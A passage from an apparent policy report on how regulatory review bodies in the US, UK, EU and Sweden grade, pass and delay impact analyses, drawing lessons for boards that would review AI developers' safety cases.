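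The data also have a gap that no statistical method can fill. The graders saw only the published analyses, so they could not compare an agency's first draft with the reviewed version. They also had no comparison group of similar rules that OIRA had not reviewed.

Agencies rarely publish a version of the analysis that marks the changes made during review. Ellig and Fike found one for a 2010 proposal to put graphic warnings on cigarette packets. During the review, the Food and Drug Administration added a table comparing the cost-effectiveness of different versions of the rule and a discussion of uncertainty, in which it admitted that the benefits might be zero. The additions clearly improved the analysis, but nobody outside government knows whether OIRA asked for them. A federal appeals court later quoted the admission when it struck down the rule. AI developers may worry that frank statements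 of doubt in a safety case will be used against them too.

### Deadlines, elections and specific instructions

Several studies use the same scores to examine the conditions under which agencies write their analyses. McLaughlin and Ellig (2011), in *Does OIRA Review Improve the Quality of Regulatory Impact Analysis?*, found that rules from 2008 with deadlines set by Congress had worse analyses and shorter reviews. Haste seemed to weaken OIRA's control over quality.

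The finding on quality did not hold among the 130 rules in Ellig's study, where deadlines had no clear connection with overall quality. Unlike the 2008 sample, Ellig's study leaves out spending and tax rules, which often have deadlines and usually have poor analyses with or without one. Another reason for the lack of a clear connection may be that agencies miss about half of the deadlines Congress sets. In a separate study, Ellig and Christopher Conover did find significantly worse analyses than usual for a group of homeland security and healthcare rules that had very short deadlines and the president's strong support.

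Rules that an administration rushes out between an election and the inauguration tend to have weaker analyses. McLaughlin and Ellig found that in 2008 these analyses scored about 23% lower than those of other rules, even though OIRA had not reviewed the rules any faster. In Ellig's larger sample, they scored about two or three points lower out of 20. OIRA may have little influence over such rules, however long it reviews them. Ellig points out that if the White House has already decided to go ahead with a rule, the agency has little reason to fear that OIRA will send it back.

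In *Trickle-down Regulatory Impact Analysis*, published in The Regulatory Review, Ellig, McLaughlin and John Morrall report little overall difference in the quality of regulatory impact analyses between the last year of the George W. Bush administration and the first two years of the Obama administration. They also found about the same quality before and after the Senate confirmed Obama's first head of OIRA, which counts against the idea that an acting head lowers standards.

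The difference they did find depended on which agencies agreed with the president. Agencies with a liberal reputation, such as the Department of Labor, tended to write better analyses under Bush, while more conservative agencies did so under Obama. The authors suspect that an agency doesn't have to work as hard to get a rule past OIRA when the White House already trusts it. In Ellig's study of all 130 rules, this pattern appears in how well agencies explained their use of the analysis, but no longer in the quality of the analysis itself. A review board that likes a particular AI developer could become lenient toward it in the same way.

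Agencies seem to respond to specific instructions. The law on energy-efficiency standards lists seven factors that the Department of Energy must consider, including the effects on manufacturers and the savings over a product's lifetime. Analyses under this law averaged 12.9 out of 20, compared with 10.4 for other rules. They scored well on costs and benefits but badly on assessing the underlying problem, which is not one of the seven factors.

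Rules with effects above $1 billion a year must include a formal analysis of uncertainty. They also scored higher for their treatment of uncertainty, though still below the level the graders considered reasonably thorough. If AI developers behave like agencies, a board will get better answers to the questions it writes down and should expect little on any others.

### Whether good analysis survives in court

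Grades would be more convincing if they predicted an outcome the graders did not control. Carrigan, Ellig and Xie (2024), in *Regulatory Impact Analysis and Litigation Risk*, tested whether rules with better analyses do better in court. They followed 126 of the rules after agencies finalized them. They counted a rule as overturned if a legal database showed that a court had struck down any section of the federal regulations that the rule added or changed. By that measure, courts overturned at least part of 23 rules, or about 18%.

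Across all 126 rules, the quality of the analysis made no clear difference to the result in court. Carrigan and colleagues then separated the 53 rules for which the agency had explained how it used the analysis from the 73 for which it had not. Among the 53, each extra point of quality (out of 20) was associated with a chance of defeat 3.7 percentage points lower. Quality still made no difference among the other 73.

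This makes sense if judges look at an agency's economics mainly when the agency relies on it. Explaining how it used its analysis could then hurt an agency in court if the analysis is poor. Carrigan and colleagues found clear evidence of this only for analyses that scored five or less, and very few scored that low.

Courts overturned few of the rules in the study, and a court can strike down a rule for reasons unrelated to its economics. Some of the rules that survived were also never at much risk. Most of the Interior Department's rules in the sample were annual limits on hunting migratory birds. The department had reused the same analysis for these limits each year, and courts never overturned any of them.

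Still, the result is some evidence that the scores measure something real. By analogy with the court cases, a review board may be able to do more with an AI safety case than with a list of test results, because it can ask whether the evidence is good enough for the decision it supports.

### Complete analyses that turn out to be wrong

The Report Card measures how complete an analysis is. Its graders did not check the science behind the figures or whether the forecasts came true. Agencies can also raise their scores with the kind of visible effort that is a risk in the formal models.

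An analysis can be complete but inaccurate, as an example in Ellig's study shows. In its analysis of a rule on inspecting catfish plants, the Department of Agriculture estimated how many salmonella infections the rule would prevent. On a checklist, this would count as a quantified benefit. But the department had assumed that salmonella was as common in catfish as in chicken, and its estimate was higher than the total number of infections ever linked to catfish. Its own risk assessment had found only one outbreak in 20 years that catfish might have caused.

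A more direct test of accuracy is to compare forecasts with what happened. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) did this for 28 rules, mostly American rules on the environment or workplace safety. The forecasts of total cost were too high for 14 rules and too low for only three.

For ordinary environmental and workplace rules, agencies' forecasts of the cost per unit of improvement were often accurate, and the inaccurate ones were about as likely to be too low as too high. The forecasts of total cost were too high largely because the rules brought about less change than the agencies expected. Some businesses did not comply, and some agencies had misjudged what would have happened without the rule. But for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits, the agencies consistently overestimated the cost per unit, partly because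 businesses found cheaper methods that nobody had foreseen.

Suppose the ministry is right that an alarm under the alarm rule costs £20 a year, but a quarter of landlords ignore the law. The total cost will be £3 million instead of £4 million, so the ministry will have overestimated it. But the benefits will also fall by a quarter, from £6.5 million to about £4.9 million. A critic who checked only the costs would think the ministry had been too cautious, even though the rule had done less good than the ministry had predicted.

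Later researchers have therefore looked at both costs and benefits. The Office of Management and Budget reviewed 47 rules in its 2005 report to Congress and concluded that agencies tended to overestimate both, and benefits more often. Winston Harrington also found that agencies overestimated both in *Grading Estimates of the Benefits and Costs of Federal Regulation* (2006), but unlike the Office, he saw no consistent bias in the ratio between them.

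These studies can only include rules for which somebody later collected data, and those rules may not be typical. The later figures are often estimates too. The studies also do not compare rules that had thorough reviews with rules that did not, so they cannot show whether review makes forecasts more accurate.

Governments could collect much more of this evidence, but they often fail to do so. The Report Card graders checked 108 American analyses for plans to evaluate the rule later, and only one analysis had a reasonably complete plan. Britain legally requires departments to review many regulations by their fifth anniversary, but more than 80 of these post-implementation reviews were overdue in April 2025, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Progress stalls on post-implementation reviews* (2026). The number fell to 47 by December 2025 and was still 47 in May 2026.

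Stephen Gibson (2026), the committee's chair, reports in *Departments are still failing to meet their legal obligations to review regulations* that the backlog of overdue reviews had fallen to 40 by November. Departments get a reminder 12 months before each review is due. Several have promised to clear their backlogs and then missed their own deadlines. The transport department finished seven of its nine overdue reviews between May and November, but four more became overdue over the same period. The committee can publicise the delays and write to senior officials, but that has not been enough to make every department comply.

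An AI review board may be able to learn faster. If a safety case forecasts how much a model will improve over a year through better prompting and tools, outsiders could check the forecast at the end of the year. They could not check a claim that the chance of a catastrophe is below one in ten million this way, because a year without a catastrophe would be very likely even if the true risk were a thousand times higher.

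### Grades for AI developers' safety frameworks

Researchers have also begun to grade AI developers' documents, though so far mostly general policies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the safety frameworks of 12 companies for SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, they give a score, the reason for it and any relevant passages from the framework, so readers can check their judgements.

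The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it was willing to accept. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, which makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its word. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear explanation.

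A company that copied, for each criterion, the best practice among the 12 frameworks would have scored 54%. The Report Card results are similar. On almost every criterion, at least one analysis got full or nearly full marks, but few analyses did well on all the criteria. In both fields, many authors could improve a good deal by copying what others already do.

The two sets of scores are not comparable, because the graders used different criteria and scales, but both sets share some weaknesses. Stelling and colleagues say that they assess whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, and that companies may not do what their documents promise. The graders also have a stake in the standard they apply, because it comes from a risk management scheme that Siméon Campos, a co-author of the paper, had published earlier with others.

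Unlike a safety case, a framework is not about one particular system, so a high score is weak evidence of whether the company tested its latest model properly. Stelling and colleagues also did not compare frameworks before and after an outside review, so their scores cannot show whether review would help.

None of these studies shows that review makes forecasts more accurate, so an AI review board should not assume that its work will. It could start collecting the missing evidence with its first case by keeping the developer's original draft and having independent graders compare it with the final version without knowing which is which. It could also ask the developer to write down a few predictions about the model before release, then publish the results a year later.

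## What pass and fail rates show

Most review bodies publish verdicts on the analyses they read, and politicians often quote the share that passed. That share depends on whether it counts first or final verdicts. Britain's Regulatory Policy Committee found 70% of recent analyses good enough when departments first submitted them, and 95% good enough in the end.

### Verdicts on first drafts and final versions

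The British figures come from the Regulatory Policy Committee's *How the quality of regulatory assessments compares across departments* (2026), which covers 122 options assessments and impact analyses under the 2023 framework. For 28% of them, the committee sent an initial review notice, which privately warns the department of a red rating. Another 2% were rated red without a notice because the department had already published the document. Only six of the 122 ended up red, so the rounded percentages imply that about 30 of the 34 analyses that received a notice were later rated green.

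Failure rates for first submissions varied widely between departments. The housing ministry's rate was 60% and the Home Office's was 50%, compared with about 14% at the transport department. Some of these rates may be based on very few submissions, because the comparison includes any department with at least five.

An earlier series covers 174 analyses published since 2020. The share that received a notice rose from 18% to 40% in the first two years and then fell to 29% (Regulatory Policy Committee, *RPC examines how the quality of Government analysis has changed over time*, 2025). The Treasury had the worst record, with notices for 60% of its analyses, while the Foreign Office received none (Regulatory Policy Committee, *RPC compares the quality of impact assessments submitted by government departments*, 2025).

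The European Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board fails a larger share of first drafts. The figures below are from its *RSB Annual Report 2023* (2024).

| Year | Impact analyses reviewed | Negative first opinions | Share negative | Negative second opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 60 | 25 | 42% | 2 |
| 2017 | 53 | 23 | 43% | 1 |
| 2018 | 76 | 21 | 28% | 1 |
| 2019 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0 |
| 2020 | 41 | 19 | 46% | 1 |
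| 2021 | 83 | 31 | 37% | 4 |
| 2022 | 70 | 24 | 34% | 0 |
| 2023 | 50 | 21 | 42% | 0 |

The Board failed 165 of 434 first drafts, or 38%, over the eight years, but only nine analyses failed twice. A few more may have failed again later, because departments had not yet resubmitted all of the 2023 failures when the Board wrote its report. The Board reviewed only three impact analyses in 2024, an election year. *Better regulation in the European Union needs a fresh start* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, still puts the share of negative opinions at about 40%.

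Many of the analyses that pass have serious faults. Of the 50 first drafts it reviewed in 2023, the Board passed six without reservations and 23 with reservations.

Sweden's equivalent, the Better Regulation Council, reviews analyses of rules that affect businesses. It gave 252 opinions in 2025 and found 41% of the analyses acceptable, down from 61% in each of the two previous years, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. The council has asked for the power to make authors resubmit poor analyses but doesn't have it, so its figure is more comparable to Britain's 70% than to Britain's 95%.

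In the United States, the nearest equivalent of a fail is a return, and OIRA rarely uses it. The main exception came after John Graham took over the office in July 2001. In about eight months, OIRA returned more than 20 rules, more than in the whole Clinton administration. Even then, it returned only a small percentage of the rules it reviewed, and returns soon became rare again.

A low number of returns does not show that agencies' analyses are good or that OIRA is weak. In Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson's model, even a powerful overseer never has to block anything. OIRA also changes many drafts without returning them. The burst of returns could mean that Graham was stricter than his predecessors or that agencies had not yet learned what he would accept, and the later fall could mean that they had learned or that he had become less strict.

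### One European file

The revision of the EU's sustainable finance disclosure rules shows how many problems can remain in an analysis that passes on the second attempt. Since 2021 the rules have required fund managers, insurers and pension providers to disclose how they deal with environmental and social factors. In 2025 a Commission department proposed simplifying them, partly by sorting products into categories and relying on less data.

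The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment / Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation* (2025) contains the Board's opinions on both the first draft of an analysis and its resubmission, so the two can be compared. The department submitted the draft on 5 June, and the Board discussed it on 2 July and gave it a negative opinion. The department resubmitted on 10 September, and the Board gave a positive opinion with reservations on 8 October, without holding a second meeting.

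| Main objection in July | Position in October |
|---|---|
| The options were too vague to assess or compare. | This was still a main objection. |
| The department had not fully assessed enough options, including repeal of the rules, or shown how its plans fitted with a separate simplification package. | The Board still wanted a full assessment of repeal. |
| The department had not shown that information based partly on estimates could help investors, cut costs and prevent greenwashing, which means making a product look greener than it is. | The analysis now discussed how to ensure that estimates used a sound method, but the Board said it did not assess the risks. |
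| There was too little information on costs and on who would bear them. | This was no longer a main objection, but the Board still asked for the costs and benefits of the different options. |

In July the Board had also asked the department to consider a narrower rule, under which only firms that choose to sell sustainable products would have to provide the standard information. It repeated the request in October in almost the same words.

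The Board noted that the analysis had improved, but the department had to make further changes before consulting the rest of the Commission. The Board would not normally check those changes in another formal review. The Commission had adopted the proposal by the time the Austrian parliament received the opinion on 20 November, about six weeks after the Board signed it. The department therefore had at most that long to revise the analysis, consult its colleagues and get the commissioners' approval.

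This file appears in the Board's statistics as one failure followed by one pass. Another 2025 file, the Industrial Accelerator Act, had the same results. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment accompanying the proposal for an Industrial Decarbonisation Accelerator Act* records a negative opinion and then permission to proceed, again on condition that the department revise the analysis.

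The text of an opinion can be more useful than the verdict because it identifies specific problems. In 2021 the Board passed the analysis behind the EU's rules on companies' sustainability reports, with reservations. In 2025 the Commission proposed to exempt smaller companies, align the size threshold with that of a related law and simplify the reporting standard. Bruegel points out that the Board had raised all three issues in its original opinion.

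### Why one pass rate fits very different reviewers

A pass rate depends on the quality of the analyses and on how well the reviewer tells good ones from bad. In this invented example, two reviewers each receive 100 analyses.

| | Careful reviewer | Lenient reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Sound analyses received | 80 | 50 |
| Share of sound analyses passed | 95% | 98% |
| Share of unsound analyses passed | 10% | 58% |
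| Sound analyses passed | 76 | 49 |
| Unsound analyses passed | 2 | 29 |
| **Pass rate** | **78%** | **78%** |
| **Share of passed analyses that are sound** | **97%** | **63%** |

If *s* is the share of analyses that are sound, *a* the share of sound ones that pass and *b* the share of unsound ones that pass, the pass rate is *sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*. The public sees the pass rate but doesn't know *s*, *a* or *b*. A pass from the careful reviewer is strong evidence that an analysis is sound, while an analysis that the lenient reviewer passes still has a more than one in three chance of being unsound.

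Checking the rejected analyses would not identify the lenient reviewer. The careful reviewer rejects 22 analyses, of which 18 are unsound. The lenient reviewer also rejects 22, but 21 of those are unsound, so the lenient reviewer would look slightly better.

A thorough second reader could quickly tell the lenient reviewer from the careful one by checking a random sample of 20 analyses that each had passed. The reader should expect to find about seven unsound analyses in the lenient reviewer's sample and fewer than one in the careful reviewer's. The Regulatory Report Card was roughly this kind of check on OIRA, and its low scores are better evidence of OIRA's standards than the number of returns is.

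### When the standard changes

A change in the pass rate is just as ambiguous, because either the analyses or the reviewers may have changed. In Sweden, a new ordinance in 2024 required analyses to cover more subjects, including the effects on business revenue and how to evaluate the rule later. The Swedish council that reviews the analyses also became stricter. It now marks a deficiency whenever an analysis omits a required subject without explaining why it is not relevant. In 2025, almost every analysis it graded under the new ordinance acceptably explained the purpose of the rule, but only 28% acceptably explained the effects on business revenue.

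The Swedish figures give a rough way to separate the effect of the new regime from a general decline in the quality of analysis. Committees of inquiry appointed before 6 May 2024 continued to work under the old ordinance, and they wrote 46 of the 51 official inquiry reports that the council reviewed in 2025. The share of acceptable inquiry reports hardly changed, from 32% in 2024 to 33% in 2025. The share fell from 60% to 35% for proposals drafted inside the ministries and from 72% to 51% for agencies' regulations.

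This suggests that the new requirements, and the council's strict reading of them, caused much of the fall. The evidence is limited, though, because the inquiry reports were few and already poor, and their own rate had dropped from 56% in 2023, before the new ordinance. The council thinks its larger number of cases probably contributed too.

The EU's Regulatory Scrutiny Board scores each first draft from 1 to 5 on 13 elements, where 3 means acceptable. Its share of negative opinions rose from 34% in 2022 to 42% in 2023, but the average score hardly changed. The Board took this as a sign that quality had not fallen. It may be right, but then something else must explain the extra failures, such as a stricter pass mark or faults in elements that affect the verdict more than the average.

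The Regulatory Scrutiny Board also reports that scores rose slightly within each verdict group, but a stricter pass mark could produce that result without any improvement in the drafts. Suppose three drafts that pass with reservations score 3.2, 2.8 and 2.6, and two that fail score 2.3 and 2.1. The group averages are 2.87 and 2.20. If the Board instead fails the draft that scored 2.6, the averages rise to 3.00 and 2.33.

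New verdicts can also make rates hard to compare. The Board gave negative opinions on none of the eight evaluations of existing laws it reviewed in 2022, and on four of eight in 2023. In early 2024 it added "positive with reservations" as a verdict on evaluations, which let it pass work it might otherwise have failed. The Swedish Better Regulation Council's *EU conference shows the need to improve quality of evaluations* (2025) reports that the Board still found that the quality of evaluations reached an all-time low that year.

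The Regulatory Policy Committee's *15 years of Independent Scrutiny of Government Regulation* (2024) reports that 81% of British analyses were fit for purpose by August 2012. That rate and the current 70% measure different things. At the time, an amber rating counted as a pass. The government later abolished amber and limited the rating of final analyses to the evidence on direct costs and benefits to business, so an analysis could get a red rating because of a dispute about accounting. In 2014 the committee gave one to the analysis of plain tobacco packaging because the health department had classed tobacco companies' lost profits as an indirect cost, which would have kept them out of the government's tally of regulatory burdens.

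The committee's more detailed grades since 2020 are some evidence that British analyses did get worse. The share of cost-benefit analyses that it rated good or satisfactory fell from 90% before April 2022 to 76% since April 2024. Over the same periods, the share for the rationale and options fell from 84% to 71%. Only the plans for monitoring and evaluation improved, from 63% to 71%. But the same committee awards the grades and sends the notices, so both would look worse if it became stricter.

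### Which analyses reach the reviewer

A pass rate covers only the documents that someone submits and the reviewer decides to assess. In its first months, from late 2009, the Regulatory Policy Committee published opinions only when it had major concerns. A pass rate calculated from those opinions would have made British analysis look much worse than it was. If people can avoid submitting weak analyses for review, the pass rate will make analysis look better than it is.

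The coverage rate can help readers judge this bias, but it depends on which proposals are counted. In 2025 the Swedish Better Regulation Council received 380 submissions and gave opinions on 66% of them. It judged that 117 of the other 128 would have only limited effects on business. Excluding those 117, its coverage rate was about 96%. The council also noticed proposals with clear effects on business that nobody had sent to it, and neither figure includes them.

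Coverage also changes over time. The Swedish council gave opinions on 38% of submissions in 2020 and 74% in 2023. The share of analyses it found acceptable rose from 53% to 61% between those years, but it was assessing a different selection of cases.

Coverage is a bigger problem in the EU, where many proposals have no impact analysis for the Board to read. In 2025 the Commission made 116 proposals under the EU's main legislative procedure, and 38 (33%) had an impact analysis. The Council of the European Union's *Handling of impact assessments within the Council* (2026) gives an average of 47% since 2014, with a low of 15% in 2024. None of the 741 pieces of secondary legislation in 2025 had an impact analysis, and neither did the Commission's large "omnibus" packages, which amend several laws at once to simplify them.

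Not all of the 2025 proposals needed an impact analysis. The Commission's rules require one only when it expects significant effects and has a real choice between options, and most secondary legislation is routine. For 43 of the proposals, the Commission published a working document that set out the evidence, but such documents do not get the same scrutiny. If the Board passes about 60% of first drafts, only about a fifth of the 2025 proposals would have had an impact analysis that passed at the first attempt.

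Since 2018, British departments have decided for themselves whether a rule's effects on business fall below the threshold for review, which was then £5 million a year. Some analyses also arrive too late. Since 2023 the committee has published a statement whenever a bill reaches Parliament without an opinion that should have been available, and Gibson (2025) wrote that bills were still arriving without one. These bills do not lower the pass rate, even if the department had good reason to expect a fail.

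### Drafting to the test

Once officials know what a reviewer looks for, they can write the analysis to satisfy the reviewer. This can help, since a good checklist reminds them of questions they might have forgotten. But they can often satisfy a requirement without doing much work. Under the Swedish council's new practice, an official who thinks that a rule won't affect competition must say so and give a reason. If the council's pass rate recovers in 2026, one explanation may be that officials have learned to add a sentence or two on each subject.

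Departments of the European Commission seem to have responded similarly, covering more subjects without analysing them much better. The Commission introduced a compulsory check of effects on competitiveness in March 2023. The share of first drafts that assessed competitiveness rose from 73% in 2022 to 88% in 2023, and the share that assessed effects on small and medium-sized firms rose from 50% to 70%. Yet the average score for the analysis of impacts improved only slightly, to 2.24 out of 5, and departments quantified benefits less often than the year before.

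Bruegel lists other additions to the EU's requirements, including tests of effects on the climate, digital policy and small firms, and asks whether they have harmed the essential parts of the analysis. Nobody has shown that they have, but the lowest of the 13 average scores in 2023 (2.20) was for the choice of options, which is central to any impact analysis. The Board complained that some departments had designed the options to support the one they already preferred. In the alarm example, the ministry could do this by comparing its rule with a plan to put five alarms in every home.

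Authors also have less reason to work on parts of the document that hardly affect the verdict. In 2023 the average score for the definition of the problem was 3.83 in drafts that received a positive opinion and 2.00 in those that failed. For plans to monitor the rule, the averages were almost the same, at 2.67 and 2.57. A positive opinion is therefore almost no evidence about whether anyone will find out later if the rule worked. The same is true of a green rating in Britain, where monitoring plans do not count towards the verdict.

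### Measuring improvement after a resubmission

The British committee and the EU Board both attribute the improvement between first and final versions to their work. The Board has more detailed evidence because it scores drafts at several stages. In 2023, the drafts that had failed improved most between the first and second submissions. The average quality was acceptable by the time departments consulted the rest of the Commission.

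Some of this improvement is surely real, but the scores probably overstate the Board's effect. The Board marks the revised draft knowing that the department has tried to follow its advice, and it may give credit for effort. It also reads drafts early, when departments would have kept working on them anyway. There is no comparison group of failed drafts that went forward without the Board's comments.

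Chance can also raise scores on resubmission. Suppose a draft deserves a score of 2.6, but the Board happens to read it harshly, gives it 2.3 and fails it. A second reading would probably produce a higher score even if the department changed nothing. Failed drafts include more than their share of these harsh readings, so their average score should rise on resubmission for this reason alone.

Specific changes to a document are better evidence of a review's effect than a rise in the document's score, because a reader can see what changed and why it mattered to the decision. In 2014 the British government wanted energy suppliers to print a machine-readable code on household bills, and its first analysis did not show why small suppliers had to take part. After the Regulatory Policy Committee objected, the department added figures showing that small firms would bear 3.2% of the costs although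 they had 0.2% of the market. The government could therefore exempt them and keep nearly all the benefits.

The committee also estimates that its corrections to departments' figures improved their accuracy by about £585 million a year over the 2010–15 parliament. This is still the committee's own account of its success, and it measures corrections to forecasts that may have been wrong even after they were corrected. But an outsider could at least compare the departments' original figures with the corrected ones.

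By analogy, a board that reviews AI safety cases should publish its verdicts on both the first draft and the final version of each safety case, any objections that remain, and the number of eligible models it never reviewed. It should also ask independent experts to re-examine a random sample of the safety cases it has passed. In its early years, when it may review only a handful, it could have all of them checked.

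## Records of review time, delay and avoidance

A pass rate omits rules that have no verdict yet, including any that a review body has held for two years. OIRA has little need to return rules to agencies if it can delay them instead. Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules*, which copies monthly totals from OIRA's database, lists about 4,360 completed reviews between January 2017 and January 2026, none of which ended in a return.

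### How long OIRA takes

OIRA publishes the agency, title, stage and any legal deadline for each rule under review, along with the date it received the draft. *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (Crews, 2026) collects the yearly averages from this log. Crews's employer, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, campaigns against regulation, but the figures come from the government.

| Year | Reviews completed | Average length (days) |
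|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 2,523 | 29 |
| 1994 | 831 | 31 |
| 2000 | 582 | 62 |
| 2011 | 740 | 58 |
| 2012 | 424 | 79 |
| 2013 | 418 | 137 |
| 2014 | 452 | 127 |
| 2017 | 237 | 68 |
| 2021 | 503 | 59 |
| 2024 | 554 | 81 |
| 2025 | 449 | 78 |

The average review time for 2025 is a poor measure of how fast the Trump administration reviews rules, because much of the waiting happened under President Biden. About 100 of that year's reviews ended in January, when the presidency changed hands, and 71 of those ended because the agency withdrew the rule.

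Crews's table gives average review times in 2025 of 40 days for economically significant rules and 89 days for the rest, but these averages don't reliably show that OIRA rushed the biggest rules. Biden had changed the label for the biggest rules in 2023, and the database counts no review from January to March 2025 as economically significant. The average for the rest therefore includes any large rules that left review in those months.

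The average review time in early 2026 can be roughly estimated from the number of rules waiting. If a queue is fairly stable, the average wait is about the number of rules in it divided by the number that leave each day. OIRA had 147 rules pending at the start of 2024 and 97 at the end, an average of 122, and finished 554 in 366 days. That gives 81 days, which matches the recorded average. In January 2026 OIRA had about 105 rules pending and finished 52, which gives 62 days, but one month is too short to show a trend. Some rules also wait much longer than average. A food-aid rule that OIRA received on 24 October 2025 was still pending in May 2026.

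### Time the log misses

The log starts when OIRA records a draft as received, so it leaves out any earlier informal review. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in 2003 that OIRA said it could have its greatest influence during that informal review. Yet OIRA held that agencies had to document only the changes made during the formal review, which was sometimes very short.

Informal review can last longer than formal review. In 2013 Curtis Copeland studied how long OIRA's reviews took for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that recommends improvements to government procedure. He interviewed senior officials from 11 agencies and departments and promised them anonymity. *Shining a Light on Office of Management and Budget Rule Review Abuse*, an account of the study by the advocacy group Center for Effective Government, reports that delays of months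 were common before formal review and that one lasted more than a year. Copeland also found economically significant rules that OIRA had cleared within a day or two of receiving them. Nobody could properly read a large rule and its analysis in that time, so the real review must have happened earlier.

This may be one reason why reviews of the biggest rules are usually shorter in the log. In 2005, for example, they averaged 39 days, compared with 59 days for other rules. Legal deadlines may be another reason, because Congress sets them more often for big rules.

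Outsiders have trouble finding out which rules are in informal review. At a hearing in the U.S. House of Representatives in the mid-2010s, a member recalled asking OIRA's administrator for a list of these rules a year earlier. The administrator had replied that he did not know what the member meant.

The formal dates can also understate how long a review took. *ACUS Examines Time it Takes the White House to Review Rules* (The Regulatory Review, 2013) reports that Copeland found some evidence that OIRA marked rules as received later than agencies had sent them. An agency can also withdraw a rule and resubmit it, which splits one long review into two shorter ones.

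### Copeland's findings and the silica rule

Copeland found that reviews averaged 51 days from 1994 to 2011, and no year's average exceeded 62. The average then rose to 79 days in 2012 and 140 in the first half of 2013. Two agencies waited more than 90 days on average in 2011, and 17 did in early 2013. OIRA exceeded the 90-day limit on 68 rules in 2010 and 133 in 2012. Based on Crews's totals, the share of reviews over the limit rose from about one in ten to almost one in three.

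Very long reviews increased most. The Center for Progressive Reform's *CPR Scholars ACUS Recommendations to OIRA Fall Short* quotes figures from Copeland showing that fewer than 2% of reviews between 1994 and 2011 took more than six months, compared with nearly 30% in early 2013.

The averages probably put the slowdown later than it happened, because a rule is counted only when its review ends. Suppose OIRA clears 90 rules in 50 days each and holds ten others. The average for that year is 50 days. The next year it clears another 90 in 50 days each and releases the ten old ones after 500 days each. The average rises to 95 days, although OIRA has stopped holding rules. Something similar happened in 2013, when old rules leaving the queue pushed the average up. *Maybe not surprising, but still upsetting* (Shaffer, 2013) reports that the number of reviews open for more than a year fell from 51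 to 27 during that year.

One of them was a proposal to protect workers from crystalline silica, a dust from cutting stone and concrete that can cause fatal lung disease. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sent the proposal to OIRA in February 2011. The review ended in August 2013 after 921 days, about ten times the normal limit, as the trade magazine Safety+Health's *Washington Update* reported. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *White House Delayed Rule to Protect Workers from Harmful Silica Dust* points out that the public could not comment until September 2013. OSHA then had to send the final rule through OIRA too, which it did around the end of 2015.

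The proposal that emerged was consistent with OSHA's earlier health rules, according to Safety+Health. That makes it less likely that the two sides spent two and a half years reworking it, though comparing it with OSHA's first draft would give better evidence.

Silica is an extreme case, and even a slow review is usually a small part of the time taken to make a rule. *The slow pace of rulemaking* (2016), from the environmental law blog Legal Planet, puts formal OIRA review at about 3–9% of the total for economically significant rules. Halving the average review would therefore save little time, while ending the few very long reviews would matter much more to the people waiting for those rules.

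### Staffing, disagreement and politics

The officials Copeland interviewed gave several reasons for the delays. Some said that OIRA had too few staff. Others said that its analysts kept asking for more information, that other departments were slow to comment, or that the White House did not want divisive or costly rules to appear before the 2012 election.

The case for blaming staffing starts with OIRA's size. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Regulators' Budget* reports that OIRA had the equivalent of 75 full-time employees when it began in 1981, and that the number has generally fallen since. The Center for Regulatory Effectiveness's *CSS Calls for OIRA Reforms to Enable Public Protections Agenda* reproduces a passage in which one official told Copeland he understood that staffing had reached an all-time low.

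A small shortage of review capacity can cause long waits. If OIRA can finish 50 reviews a month and receives 60 rules, its backlog grows by ten a month. After a year, 120 extra rules are waiting, and a new one must wait about ten weeks before anyone starts reviewing it, even if nobody in the White House objects to it.

*Organizational Capacity, Regulatory Review, and the Limits of Political Control* (Bolton, Potter and Thrower, 2016) argues that researchers have paid too much attention to politics and too little to organizational capacity. The paper uses data on more than 22,000 regulations that OIRA reviewed. In its theory, politics and capacity both affect review, and each can change the effect of the other. For example, a president may want a favourite rule out quickly, but an overloaded office may be unable to review it in time, or may do so only by delaying other rules.

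OSHA seems to have faced this choice. A later *Washington Update* in Safety+Health reports that OSHA sent OIRA a final rule on slips, trips and falls in July 2015. Nearly six months later, OSHA withdrew the rule before OIRA had finished reviewing it and submitted the final silica rule the same day. The magazine took this as a sign that OIRA could not handle more than two OSHA rules at a time. OIRA's budget was then about $9 million, less than 2% of OSHA's.

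Staffing explains the 2012 slowdown less well. OIRA completed 43% fewer reviews than in 2011, yet they took three weeks longer on average. Judging by the officials' accounts, its staff did not shrink nearly that much in a year. Each review may have involved more work, since some officials complained of extra requests for analysis. But reviews would also have become fewer and longer if rules were being held back for political reasons.

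Other evidence supports this. Seven current and former administration officials told the Washington Post that the White House had delayed important rules before the election, including the one on silica. The number of very old reviews then fell by almost half in 2013, after the election. Howard Shelanski became head of OIRA in the middle of that year, and GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Timeliness of OIRA Reviews* describes his efforts to reduce the number of extended reviews. If OIRA had simply lacked analysts, it could not easily have cleared so many of its oldest reviews so soon. But the election cannot fully explain the silica delay, because OIRA kept that proposal for another nine months after Obama had won.

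The right remedy for delay depends on its cause. If analysts are overloaded, the government can hire more of them or send them fewer rules. A strict deadline would get rules out sooner, but the reviews might be worse. Ellig and Fike found that shorter reviews were associated with lower-quality analyses, though they could not show that one caused the other.

If the agency and OIRA really disagree, more analysts will not help much, because someone with authority over both has to decide. The Administrative Conference also suggested that when OIRA cannot finish on time, it should consider returning the rule with a public letter that explains why. This would at least replace an unexplained delay with a decision that people could criticise.

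Limiting how long rules are held for political reasons requires a deadline with consequences, and the current deadline has very few. OIRA often asks the agency itself to request an extension, which has no maximum length, and Copeland's interviewees knew of no penalty for finishing late. Hiring more analysts would not speed up a rule that analysts finished reviewing months ago and that is now waiting for a politician's approval.

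### European timetables and earlier review

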